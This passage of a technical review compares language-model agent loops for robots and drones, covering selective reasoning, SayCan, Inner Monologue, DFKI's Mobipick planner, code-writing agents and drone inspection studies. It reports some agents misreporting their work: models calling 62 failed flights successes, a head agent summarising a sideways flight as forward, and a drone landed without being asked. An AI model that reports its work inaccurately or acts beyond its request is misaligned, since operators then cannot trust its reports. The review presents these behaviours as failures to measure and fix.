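| Task | Full reasoning: success (%) | Reasoning tokens | Selective: success (%) | Reasoning tokens | Turns with no thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6 | 2,073 | 73.3 | 1,403 | 70 |
| WebShop | 52.0 | 2,702 | 53.4 | 535 | 56 |
| AppWorld | 65.3 | 3,545 | 65.1 | 1,900 | 52 |
| DeepSearch | 35.8 | 2,163 | 35.0 | 822 | 6 |

Selective thinking cut reasoning by 32% to 80%, while success changed by no more than 1.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving in total cost would be smaller, because the token counts exclude the model's input.

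When answering questions, the trained model still thought at almost every turn but saved tokens by writing shorter thoughts. In the other environments, it skipped the thought in more than half of its turns. This pattern is similar to the one Yao and colleagues chose by hand.

Asking an untrained model to reason selectively worked much less well. With the original sparse prompting, Qwen3.5 9B wrote 2,126 reasoning tokens per ScienceWorld attempt, compared with 2,210 when it reasoned as usual, and its success rate stayed near 20%. A "think" tool also made little difference. A simpler training method gave the model a small bonus for each successful attempt, in proportion to the turns it took without reasoning. This method reached 68.7% success on AppWorld, higher than the more elaborate method, but used more tokens.

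The training method matters in simpler tool-calling tasks too. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B thought on only about half of its calls, but at length. When trained on pairs of better and worse responses, it thought on every call. It learned to think rarely and briefly, with little loss of accuracy, only when the researchers also filtered its training samples for efficiency.

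### A loop against a single attempt

Some tasks may not need a loop. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) compared ReAct with a single attempt at controlling a smart home. It used 250 requests from the hardest category of the HomeBench benchmark, in which each request involves several devices. It scored the commands with F1, which is high only if the model issues most of the required commands and few wrong ones.

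The researchers also tested a single attempt with a prompt that software had optimised using 441 training examples. The paper's abstract refers to "fine-tuned" models, but this method changes the prompt, not the model's parameters. A separate test of 25 cases covered failures such as power cuts and offline devices.

| Model | Several devices: single attempt | With optimised prompt | ReAct | Failures: single attempt | ReAct |
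|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.7 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4 | 52.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 37.7 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

On requests involving several devices, ReAct scored lower than a single attempt with five of the six models. Most of the differences are under two points, and only Gemma's drop of 6.6 points exceeds the stated margin of error of 6.2. ReAct therefore brought no clear benefit here, although it uses more computation by running the model several times. A likely reason is that the prompt already lists the devices and available commands, which leaves the agent little to discover by acting.

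Recovering from a failure should suit a loop better, since the agent has to find out what went wrong. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that agents generally did better on these cases, and recommend single attempts for ordinary requests and agents for failures. But ReAct's average advantage over a single attempt was only 0.2 points across the six models, and the margins of error on the individual scores were about 5 to 10 points. The advice about failures is plausible, but 25 cases are too few to confirm it.

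## Connecting the loop to a robot's skills

A text game accepts a command like "open fridge 1" directly, but a robot moves only when software sends numbers to its motors. Before a language model can run a robot in a loop, a builder has to supply four things that a text game already has: a list of skills the model can call by name, a description in words of the robot's surroundings, a success or failure message after each skill, and rules about the robot's body, such as that it can hold only one object at a time. Google researchers built early versions of these parts in 2022, before the ReAct paper came out.

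### SayCan

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. SayCan prevented this by having the model only score skills from a fixed list. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills for a wheeled robot with one arm, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and tested the system with the skills that worked best.

At each step, SayCan picks the skill $k$ with the highest value of

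$$p(\ell_k \mid i, \text{skills so far}) \times p(c_k \mid s, \ell_k).$$

The first factor is the probability the language model gives the description $\ell_k$ as the next step in carrying out instruction $i$. The second is the estimated chance that the robot will complete the skill from its current state $s$, an event written $c_k$. Suppose someone asks for an apple and none is in view. The model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If the chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple.

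The estimated chance of success comes from a neural network that Google trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The skills could run on a different network, trained to imitate people, because networks trained that way succeeded more often. The estimate could therefore be wrong for the network that moved the arm.

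Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM 540B on 101 instructions. Three people judged each attempt, and two had to agree that it was a success. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of instructions and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, those figures fell to 81% and 60%, so the new room affected the skills much more than the planning.

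When the researchers removed the chance of success and used only the language model's preference, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. They write that grounding plans in the chance of success "nearly doubles" performance. These totals do not support that claim, although grounding did halve the share of bad plans. It helped most on 11 instructions that depended on what the robot had already done, raising correct plans from 18% to 64%.

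A robot can fail a task despite a correct plan if its skills are unreliable. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them. It also received no success or failure messages, and the program added each skill's description to the record whether or not the skill had worked. The next estimates used a new camera image, but the language model could not tell from the text that the robot had, for example, dropped a can.

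### Inner Monologue

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing feedback as text in the prompt. After each skill, the model could read whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were visible. In some tests it could also ask a person a question. In one example, the researchers made a purple block too heavy for the robot to lift. After the robot failed to lift it, a person told the model that the block was too heavy, and the model proposed finding a lighter one and completed the task.

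The clearest test used a real robot arm that had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort food from condiments. The researchers added random errors to its movements so that it would sometimes miss. When the model received a list of objects only at the start, the robot succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, instead telling the model whether each step had succeeded raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. Without list updates, the plan tended to leave out objects that were hidden at first, and without success messages, the robot did not retry a failed grasp. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the gap between 20% and 90% is too large to be chance.

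The team also added feedback to SayCan in the office kitchen. In some of the 120 runs, a person deliberately made a skill fail.

| Task | SayCan (%) | With success messages (%) | With success messages and object lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Moving objects and driving | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Moving objects, with interference | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
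| Moving objects and driving, with interference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All runs | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

Feedback helped most when someone interfered, because SayCan had no way to notice the failure and try again. Figures such as 12.5% and 44.4% match one success in eight and four in nine, so each row is probably based on a small number of runs.

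In the kitchen, a person supplied the object lists for the 60.4% result. The 48.7% is a fairer estimate of how a robot would perform alone, because a trained image classifier produced the success messages. When such a classifier misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step, and when it wrongly reports one, the model continues as if the step were done. Huang and colleagues also saw the model ignore correct feedback and call for objects that were not there.

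### The DFKI system

Inner Monologue concentrated on observations, and ReAct added thoughts of any kind. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) combines the two on a modern robot. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) presented the system in April 2026. It is a good case to study because the team published its prompts and reported what went wrong.

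The main robot, Mobipick, has one arm on a wheeled base and a camera at the end of the arm. It works among three tables that hold objects such as a screwdriver, a power drill, a multimeter and a blue box. When someone speaks to it, speech recognition turns the words into text, and four language-model agents share the work:

- The **router** (GPT-5 mini) decides whether the person wants a conversation or an action.
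- The **chatbot** (GPT-5 mini) answers questions and makes small talk.
- The **planner and executor** (OpenAI's o3) runs the loop that controls the robot.
- The **goal completion critic** (o4-mini) reads the log afterwards and decides whether the planner should continue.

The team added the critic because the planner sometimes explained how to do a task and then stopped without moving. The critic's prompt in DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record* allows three verdicts: the robot achieved the goal, it made a serious attempt but is blocked, or it should continue. Driving and picking count as a serious attempt, but talking usually does not. The critic has no tools, so it cannot check the room. If the log contains an outdated report of where things are, the critic has the same wrong information as the planner.

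The planner has four tools. `reflect` records a thought and returns only "ok", much like the fixed reply to a thought in the household game used by Yao and colleagues. `act` runs one skill: navigate, move the arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen or speak. A third tool returns a snapshot of the robot's surroundings, and a fourth checks for events, such as a spoken interruption or someone pressing the emergency stop.

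Most of the engineering is in the code that `act` calls. Navigation, object recognition, grasp planning and arm control already existed, and Lima, Günther and colleagues (2023) had wrapped them in a simple Python interface with a simulator. Each skill returns a short text. If a grasp fails, the program extracts the reason from the robot's logs, such as the object being out of the arm's reach. Lima and colleagues consider this essential, because a model that isn't given the reason for a failure may generate a plausible but made-up one.

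The snapshot is also text. Software converts what the camera detects into statements such as `on(multimeter_1, table_3)`, but only for a table that the arm has pointed the camera at. The snapshot lists other objects where the camera last detected them, even if someone has since moved them. The robot has no sensor to detect whether the gripper is holding anything, so the planner has to rely on its own record.

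A worked example in the prompt, for picking up a screwdriver from another table, shows how the tools fit together:

1. The planner reflects that it needs to know where the screwdriver is and whether the arm is folded in.
2. The snapshot places the screwdriver on table 1 and the arm in its home position.
3. The robot drives to table 1. The skill returns "success", and the event check returns nothing.
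4. The planner reflects that its estimate of the screwdriver's position is now unreliable, because the robot has moved and doesn't know its own location precisely.
5. The robot looks at table 1 again to get an accurate position.
6. The robot picks up the screwdriver.

The fourth step has no equivalent in a text game, where a knife stays on "countertop 1" however the agent gets there.

### The eight parts of the prompt

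The planner's prompt, which DFKI also published, supplies the knowledge about the robot's body. The team divides it into eight parts.

| Part | Example from the Mobipick prompt |
|---|---|
| Description of the robot and its world | One arm, so it can pick up only one object at a time |
| Sample snapshot | Screwdriver 2 is on table 1 |
| Operating rules | Fold the arm in before driving |
| What objects are for | The box can carry several objects, but not heavy ones |
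| Rules of thumb | Placing often fails, so do it as late as possible |
| List of actions | Navigate, perceive, pick, place |
| Worked examples | 18 tasks, including a refusal to swim to Alaska |
| Past failures | Checking for events three times in a row |

To move the system to another robot, the team mostly rewrote the description, the list of actions and the facts about objects, then connected `act` to the new robot's skills. Adapting it to Valdemar, a farm robot that drives between plants and scans them, took about a day. It was this quick only because Valdemar already had working skills with a similar Python interface.

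Writing the rules was difficult. The team had to repeat important safety rules in several places, and the planner still occasionally broke them. For example, the rule against placing an object on a table without looking first appears in the operating rules, the rules of thumb, the worked examples and the past failures.

Three of the examples also mistakenly call a skill named "drive", although the list of actions has only "navigate". An error like this could have ruined a run in the ALFWorld experiments, where models copied their exemplars closely. Here `act` accepts only the listed actions, and an invalid request produces an error message that the planner can use to correct itself.

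### The seven experiments

Lima and colleagues describe their tests as proof-of-concept demonstrations. They report what the robots did but not the success rates or, for most experiments, the number of runs. The abstract mentions deployment on two physical robots, but the team tested the farm robot only in simulation. The project page for *Agentic AI for Robot Control* labels its three experiments accordingly.

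In **Experiment 1**, Mobipick's task was to put the multimeter in the box and bring it to table 2. In most runs, it found the multimeter and the box, put the multimeter in the box, and delivered both. Sometimes it placed the box without checking for free space, which the prompt forbids. It also took detours, such as finding the multimeter, leaving it to look for the box, and then coming back.

In **Experiment 2**, the request was to pick any tool suitable for driving screws, which fit both the screwdriver and the power drill. The prompt included a warning that the screwdriver is hard to grasp, but the planner chose it because it was lighter. The arm's planned movement would have hit the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. At the next event check, the planner received a report of the stop and waited. Once the person released the button, the planner tried the screwdriver again. The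 person then asked for the power drill instead, and the robot picked it up.

In their slides from April 2026, Lima and colleagues list the choice of the screwdriver as a successful use of common sense. It was a reasonable reading of the words, but it nearly led to the arm hitting the table. The motion-planning software also failed, since it should not have produced a path through the table. The loop reacted well to the stop and to the change of mind, but it handled the risky grasp badly, retrying it with nothing changed.

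**Experiment 3** tested planning ahead. Mobipick had to carry a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. The robot has to turn its arm to look at a table, which tips over any box it is holding, so it could not inspect table 2 while carrying the box. The planner had it inspect table 2 first, then fetch the box and put it down in the space it had seen. The robot did this without a collision, and nothing fell out of the box.

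The published prompt contains the answer, so this may not show foresight. One of the two past failures in the prompt describes the same task, with the same tables and a multimeter in the box, and explains that the robot should have inspected table 2 before fetching it. A worked example follows nearly the same plan. If the experiment used the prompt as published, it shows that the planner can apply a lesson written in its prompt, which is useful but much easier than working out the plan itself.

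In **Experiment 4**, a long task, Mobipick had to bring every object to table 2. It used the box to carry several at once. It also brought a bottle of bleach that the prompt never mentions, so it was not limited to objects named there. While it was grasping the bottle, a cable on the arm became too tight and triggered the emergency stop, but the robot resumed after a person intervened.

The planner relied on an old view of table 2 when it put the box down there. The placement worked only because the table still had plenty of room. At the end of the task, the robot drove back to table 1 to check that it was empty, because its information might be out of date. A new check would have been more useful at table 2, where outdated information could have caused a collision, than at table 1, where a mistake would have done no harm.

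**Experiment 5** was the first with the simulated farm robot, which had to scan five named points. In typical runs, the robot checked its battery, left its shelter, scanned each point and returned. The team saw no problems.

Experiment 6 made the battery run low partway through. The robot went back to charge, then resumed its route where it had stopped. Nobody had told it how much to charge, and it chose 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs.

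In **Experiment 7**, the robot received impossible requests. It refused to fly to Paris because it cannot fly and Paris is outside its working area. It also refused to do a somersault, but offered driving patterns instead, which it could not do either.

Lima and colleagues say that limiting the robot to valid skill calls kept it safe in this last test. That explanation holds for flying and somersaults, because the robot has no skills for them, but the limit would not have helped in Experiment 2, where picking up the screwdriver was a valid call.

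Together, the experiments show that the loop can run a real robot through long tasks and recover from some interruptions. They can't show how often it succeeds or which parts of the prompt matter. The team's slides list both as future work, including tests that remove the rules of thumb or past failures from the prompt and measure the effect.

### Why the planner cannot interrupt a long movement

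Experiment 6 also exposed a limit of the loop itself. The planner learns about events by polling, which means calling the event check and reading the answer. It cannot do this while a skill is running, because the program waits for the skill to finish before running the planner again. If the battery drops to "low" just after the robot sets off for a distant plant, the robot keeps driving away from its charger until it reaches the plant and the planner can check for events and turn it back.

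Neither a faster model nor more reminders in the prompt would solve this. The model is idle during the movement, and the planner didn't reliably follow the reminders it already had. It sometimes checked for events several times in a row, even though it had been given a rule, worked examples and a past failure to discourage this. A builder could avoid the unreliable checking by having the program attach any new events to the result of every skill, so the planner wouldn't need to check for them.

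Interrupting a movement requires changes below the language model. Lima and colleagues suggest making each skill cancellable and running a separate monitor alongside it that can stop it halfway. The alternative is to divide a long drive into short stretches and check between them, which adds calls to the model. The emergency stop in Experiment 2 worked because it did not depend on the loop. It disabled the arm immediately, and the planner was notified afterwards.

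### Writing a program in advance

The DFKI planner chooses one skill at a time. A model can instead write a program that calls the skills, and the robot runs it. *ALRM*, the robot-arm system mentioned earlier, offers both modes. The idea of having the model write a program dates from 2022, the same year as SayCan. In *Code as Policies*, Google researchers showed a language model a few commands with matching code, and it wrote code for new commands. The programs could read the output of an object detector and contain loops, so a robot could keep adjusting its movement without calling the model again.

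People or software can also run a program again after the attempt that produced it, compare it with an earlier version, correct the part that fails and store it for later tasks, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out. Software can also check the program before the robot moves. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes such a check for behaviour trees, which are structured plans made of skills and conditions. The check compares each generated tree with a list of the skills and combinations that the robot allows. Nobody can check the DFKI planner's whole plan in advance, because the planner chooses each action only after receiving the result of the last.

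The drawback is that the program's structure is fixed once it starts, so it can respond to a failure only if the code already provides for it. A program for the box task could include the instruction "if the box is not empty, inspect the destination first", but the model would have to write that instruction before the robot had looked into the box.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks. Both used the same tools, each of which performs a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, the model wrote a single program, which ran without further input from the model. In the other, the model looked at the result of each tool before choosing the next. Each row of the table covers 25 attempts.

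| Model | When it decides | Success (%) | Minutes per attempt | Output tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | In advance | 24 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | After each tool | 52 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | In advance | 24 | 15.1 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | After each tool | 60 | 13.4 | 20.0 |

Deciding the next step after each tool call, rather than writing the program in advance, raised the success rate across both models from 24% to 56%. Half of that gain came from one task, swapping blocks, where the models succeeded in nine of ten attempts with feedback and one of ten without. On the other four tasks combined, they succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts with feedback and 11 of 40 without. Writing the program in advance saved time with GPT-6 Astra, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it took longer and used almost twice as many tokens.

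A model can also write short programs, looking at the results of each before writing the next. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 700 simulated tasks. One agent called a single tool at a time. The other wrote a few lines of Python that could call several tools, check the results and retry before returning control to the model. In one case, a short program replaced four model calls for lowering and releasing a bowl, and calculated the right height from the scene.

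| Measure | One tool at a time | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 63.1 | 71.7 |
| Model calls per task | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Input tokens per task | 788,000 | 276,000 |
| Cost per task | $1.63 | $0.74 |

The last three rows cover only tasks that both agents solved. The program-writing agent solved 96 tasks that the tool-calling agent failed, and the reverse happened on 36, so the difference in success is not due to chance. It may partly reflect the test's rules, though, because both agents had the same limit on model calls and a program does more per call. The saving in tokens is also partly due to images, because the tool-calling agent received three camera images after every movement while the program-writing agent received only those it asked for.

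Ge and colleagues' programs ran to the end of the task, whereas Si and colleagues used shorter programs and returned to the model about nine times per task. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. The tools that worked best for Ge and colleagues were also code, which another agent had written beforehand. Both results favour using code for a predictable series of movements and returning to the model when the next step depends on how those movements turned out.

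Longer programs make the interruption problem worse. In Si and colleagues' setup, the model received a timeout message if a program ran for more than 300 seconds, but the program kept running, and any new program had to wait for it to finish. On a real robot, the model could treat a movement as finished while the arm was still moving. A timeout therefore needs to stop the robot as well as end the model's wait.

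In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to turn a request such as "make the humanoid walk forward without falling" into a reinforcement learning problem. The agents define what the robot can sense, how it can move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends, then write the simulator code. Training produces a policy, a small controller that runs without any language model.

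The researchers argue that using language models as acting agents brings too much uncertainty and risk, especially in industry, whereas experts can inspect a design before anyone uses it. This approach suits a behaviour that the robot will repeat many times and that needs constant fast corrections, such as walking. It is a poor fit for a one-off request to tidy three tables, because a new task needs a new design and more training. Je-Gal and colleagues also warn that code may run without errors and still define a problem from which the robot cannot learn. A policy that works can join the list of skills that a planner can call by name.

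## Flying drones with the loop

A drone needs much the same supporting software as the robots in DFKI's experiments. The onboard autopilot keeps the aircraft stable, so the language model only has to decide where to fly and what to do there.

*A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (Herron, Lee and colleagues at Hitachi America, September 2025) compares three loops on the same simulated drone tasks. Its system is designed for industrial inspections, such as flying to a pressure gauge and reading it. One language model, the head agent, turns the user's request into a numbered plan for each drone and describes the expected outcome. Each drone has a worker agent that carries out its plan by calling commands to take off, land, move, rotate, tilt the camera or take a picture. The worker can also call tools that analyse images.

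The researchers gave the workers one of three loops:

- **Act-only.** The model reads the plan and the record so far, then calls a command.
- **ReAct.** The model writes a reason and an intended action, and a second call to the model turns the intention into a command.
- **ReActEval.** This adds a third call after each command. The model compares the drone's new state with the plan, decides whether the task is finished and writes notes for the next step.

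Even the Act-only worker has the head agent's written plan, so it is closer to the plan-first agents in the ALFWorld dispute than to an agent with no thoughts. The comparison therefore tests what reasoning during the flight adds to a plan made beforehand.

### Scoring and results

The test had 16 tasks worth 63 points. The eight easy tasks needed one or two commands per drone. The five medium tasks spelled out longer sequences, such as flying both drones in a 3-metre square. The three hard tasks left more for the models to work out, for example, how two drones should photograph the four corners of a room.

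Each correct command earned a point on the easy and medium tasks, and each completed sub-task earned one on the hard tasks. Scoring stopped at the first wrong command, even if the drone then corrected it. ReActEval therefore got no credit for recovering from mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to evaluate each action.

| Model | Loop | Easy (of 14) | Medium (of 36) | Hard (of 13) | All points (%) | Computing time, medium tasks (s) |
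|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Act-only | 14 | 21 | 1 | 57.1 | 5.8 |
| | ReAct | 14 | 18 | 2 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| | ReActEval | 14 | 13 | 2 | 46.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Act-only | 13 | 30 | 4 | 74.6 | 7.3 |
| | ReAct | 13 | 30 | 2 | 71.4 | 7.5 |
| | ReActEval | 13 | 34 | 4 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | Act-only | 14 | 33 | 3 | 79.4 | 19.8 |
| | ReAct | 14 | 29 | 4 | 74.6 | 21.6 |
| | ReActEval | 14 | 34 | 6 | 85.7 | 21.4 |
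| o3 | Act-only | 13 | 32 | 5 | 79.4 | 27.9 |
| | ReAct | 14 | 32 | 6 | 82.5 | 40.1 |
| | ReActEval | 13 | 34 | 10 | 90.5 | 30.6 |

ReActEval was the worst of the three loops with GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, and the best with the other three models. Herron and colleagues conclude that the extra evaluation helps only if the model is capable enough to use it. Plain ReAct scored two or three points below Act-only with three of the four models, and two points above it with o3.

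These differences are small for a test like this. With every model, the best and worst loops are only six or seven points apart. Flying both drones in a square takes at least eight moves, so one early mistake on that task could lose more points than that gap. On the hard tasks with o3, ReActEval scored 10 points, ReAct 6 and Act-only 5, but the four corners of the room alone are worth four points. The researchers do not report repeating any runs, although a language model can give different answers to the same request.

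The most consistent result was on the medium tasks, where ReActEval scored 34 out of 36 with each of the three stronger models, ahead of both other loops each time. A real benefit is plausible, but all three models were tested on the same five tasks, so these aren't three independent tests. The comparison is also complicated for o4-mini and o3. OpenAI trained both to reason before they reply, so their Act-only workers were probably doing some reasoning that the loop didn't require.

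### How "forward 4 metres" became a sideways flight

Herron and colleagues print a transcript that shows how evaluation can make things worse. The request was for drone 1 to fly forward 4 metres, take a picture and describe it. The drone started at (0, 0, 0), where the three numbers are its distance to the right, forward and up. Flying forward 4 metres should therefore take it to (0, 4, 0), plus the metre of height it gains at take-off. GPT-4.1 nano, running ReActEval, did the following:

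1. It wrote that moving forward 4 metres along the y-axis would bring the drone to (4, 0, 0). This has the right axis in words but the wrong one in numbers. The drone took off.
2. It moved the drone forward 4 metres, to (0, 4, 1). This was the right place to take the picture. But in its evaluation, the model compared this position with (4, 0, 0) and recommended moving 4 metres to the right.
3. It followed that recommendation, and the drone arrived at (4, 4, 1). The model now wrote that the drone had reached its target, although this position matched neither the request nor the mistaken coordinates.
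4. It took a picture and declared the task complete without describing what was in it.

The head agent then reported that the drone had moved forward 4 metres and taken a picture, but did not mention that the drone had flown sideways or that the description was missing.

The movement in the second step was correct but was judged to be an error in the evaluation. The model never checked the coordinates against the user's words. In each later thought, it treated (4, 0, 0) as part of the plan and explained the drone's position in relation to it.

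The researchers blame the model's limited ability, but their prompt may have contributed. The head agent's worked example makes the same mistake, turning "move forward 5 meters" into a move to (5, 0, 1), while the worker's example correctly treats forward as the y-axis. In the transcript, the worker writes that the plan specifies (4, 0, 0), so the head agent may have copied the bad example and left the worker to reconcile the plan with the drone's real position. The stronger o4-mini completed this task without the error, but it may have been better at handling a faulty prompt. Correcting the example might have narrowed the gap between the models.

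The successful o4-mini run also has a flaw. After analysing the picture, the model wrote that no further actions were required, but then landed the drone without being asked. The prompt for the action step requires a command every time, so the worker could not choose to do nothing. A builder can avoid this by checking whether the task is complete before asking for another command, or by offering a "finish" command as the original ReAct did.

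### Stopping early and computing time

ReActEval reduced wrong and repeated commands, but all three loops stopped too early about equally often. In one failure, a drone sent to report the status of a pressure gauge at (4, 18, 6) flew to the right place, took a picture and stopped without reading the gauge. An evaluation step cannot reliably prevent this, because the model that overlooked the last part of the task also decides whether the task is complete. The head agent caused only four failures in the whole study, all from missing or mixed-up drone numbers.

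The choice of model affected computing time much more than the choice of loop. On medium tasks, GPT-4.1 took about 7 seconds with every loop, while o3 took between 28 and 40. These times exclude flight time because the simulator completed every movement instantly.

The times are also surprisingly short. A medium task needs about seven commands on average, and ReActEval runs the model three times per command. GPT-4.1 would have needed to make more than 20 calls in 7.2 seconds, or about three per second, and write a short explanation in most of them. The published figures may therefore cover less than a whole task, which makes them unreliable for estimating how long a real drone would hover between movements.

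### A larger test of checking the result

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiUAV-Plat*, ran a much larger simulated test, with 1,500 tasks and fleets of 3 to 30 drones. They compared ReAct with their own loop, Agent4Drone, which adds a shared memory, short plans and a check of the result. Agent4Drone raised the share of tasks passed from 30.6% to 57.9% with Doubao 2 Pro, the weaker model, and from 63.6% to 70.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

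The weaker model gained more, the reverse of the pattern in the Hitachi study. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 nano judged its own work against a mistaken plan, whereas Agent4Drone used feedback from the simulator's task checker to decide whether to retry. ReAct had access to the same feedback, but its loop had no fixed step for acting on it. Zhang and colleagues added memory, planning and checking together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

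The additions also did some harm. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Agent4Drone passed 211 tasks that ReAct had failed, but failed 111 that ReAct had passed. Real inspections also rarely come with ready-made software for checking whether the job is done.

### Revising waypoints from aerial images

*UAV-CodeAgents* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2025) uses the loop to find destinations in an aerial image, whereas the Hitachi drones received theirs in words or coordinates. One agent, which manages the airspace, has a vision-language model describe the image, interprets the description in light of the user's request, and marks the pixels that show places worth visiting. These become waypoints, ordered so that the drone visits the most likely fires first. A second agent flies the route, examines the new pictures and reports back. If the pictures do not confirm a suspected fire, the first agent can send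 the drone for a closer look or a view from another angle.

The researchers tested this on 30 images with one deliberately vague message, "I've heard there are fires in our area." The system succeeded on 28 images at a temperature of 0.5 and on 26 at 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The system took an average of 97 seconds at the lower setting and 105 at the higher one. Sautenkov and colleagues recommend the lower setting for reliability, but a difference of two images is too small to support that advice.

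The simulated flight was also very simple. The program moved a cropping window in straight lines across the aerial image and treated each crop as the drone's view. The simulation left out wind, obstacles and movement errors, and a crop cannot show a building from a new angle. The researchers did not test a version that planned its waypoints once and never revised them. The 93% success rate therefore shows that the whole system can find fires in these images, but it does not show that the loop helped.

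### What changed in real flights

Herron and colleagues also flew two real drones in a mock industrial setting. They say the tasks were significantly harder there and suspect the models had trouble turning a general goal into precise movements, but they give no success rates. Three studies from 2026 provide more detail.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to small quadcopters through a server with 98 callable tools. The aircraft flew in netted cages, no higher than 3 metres and no faster than 2 metres per second, while a safety pilot held a switch that could cut the motors. Twenty-five of the 27 scored flights passed.

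That rate leaves out many failed attempts. In one task, the model had to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. Five models each completed it on two aircraft, but those ten successes took 20 attempts. Since only two of the 27 scored flights failed, the rate excludes at least eight of the ten failed attempts at this task.

The models were also bad at waiting. In nine real flights, the model had to hold position for a set time, and none of the holds came within two seconds of it. Five of the nine prompts set only a minimum time, and all five of those holds met it. In simulation, the requested hold was about ten seconds, and the actual holds lasted from 1 to 27 seconds. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call, such as a request for the drone's status. Each call took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending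 on the model. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a timed "wait" command and including the time in every status message.

In Hitachi's simulator, a correct command succeeded immediately, so "success" meant that the drone had arrived. On a real autopilot, it may mean only that the aircraft has accepted the command. Of 1,037 simulated and real flights, 124 failed, and the model reported 62 of those failures as successes. In 23 of the 62, the server had sent a true message that was easy to mistake for completion, most often "success" before the drone had moved. In 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim. Observations should therefore include the drone's measured position and whether it has arrived, and the operator should rely on that record over the model's summary.

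For fixed missions, an ordinary script was faster than the models and kept exact time. The models were more useful when the destination was not known in advance. In one simulated mission, the models had to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. They passed 37 of 51 trials.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real flights more directly. At each step, the model sees the view from the drone's camera and chooses to fly towards a point in the image, turn, think, or declare that it has arrived. A flight succeeds only if the model declares arrival while the drone is near the target and can see it. The table gives success rates in percent, with ten real flights for each model and type of target.

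| Model | Seconds per decision | Still target: simulated | Still target: real | Moving target: simulated | Moving target: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 77.5 | 90 | 51.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 52.5 | 40 | 40.0 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.4 | 23.8 | 20 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge 2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 35.0 | 60 | 27.5 | 50 |

Gemini did well with still targets in both settings, but in real flight it lost every moving target, even at only 15 centimetres per second. The video and command links added to the model's own delay at every step. The small fine-tuned model decided about six times as fast as Gemini and had the best overall result in real flight, 55% against Gemini's 45%. Before fine-tuning, it had never succeeded because it never declared arrival.

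The real and simulated tests also differed in their rooms, targets, time limits and required distance from the target. Easier conditions may partly explain the small model's improvement in real flight, but Gemini's drop from about half to none is harder to explain that way.

Park and colleagues also tested whether thinking helps, though only in simulation. When a model chooses "think", the drone hovers while the model fills in a short form about what it sees and what to do next. Removing this option raised the average success rate with moving targets from 29.1% to 37.8% across ten models. Judging from the overall averages, success with still targets fell from about 35% to 30%, a smaller change that could be due to chance. Removing the option also changed the prompt to include an instruction for a stuck model to turn or move, so the time saved by not hovering may not explain the whole gain.

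One way to avoid making the drone wait for the model is to have the model reason during flight. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *QuadAgent*, address the same problem that DFKI's team had on the ground, where the model could not run during a movement. A ReAct agent sends the drone a path and then goes idle, so the program can respond to new instructions. Meanwhile, background agents use a map made in advance to look up the places needed for later parts of the task. A separate neural network on the drone adjusts its steering 30 times a second to avoid obstacles.

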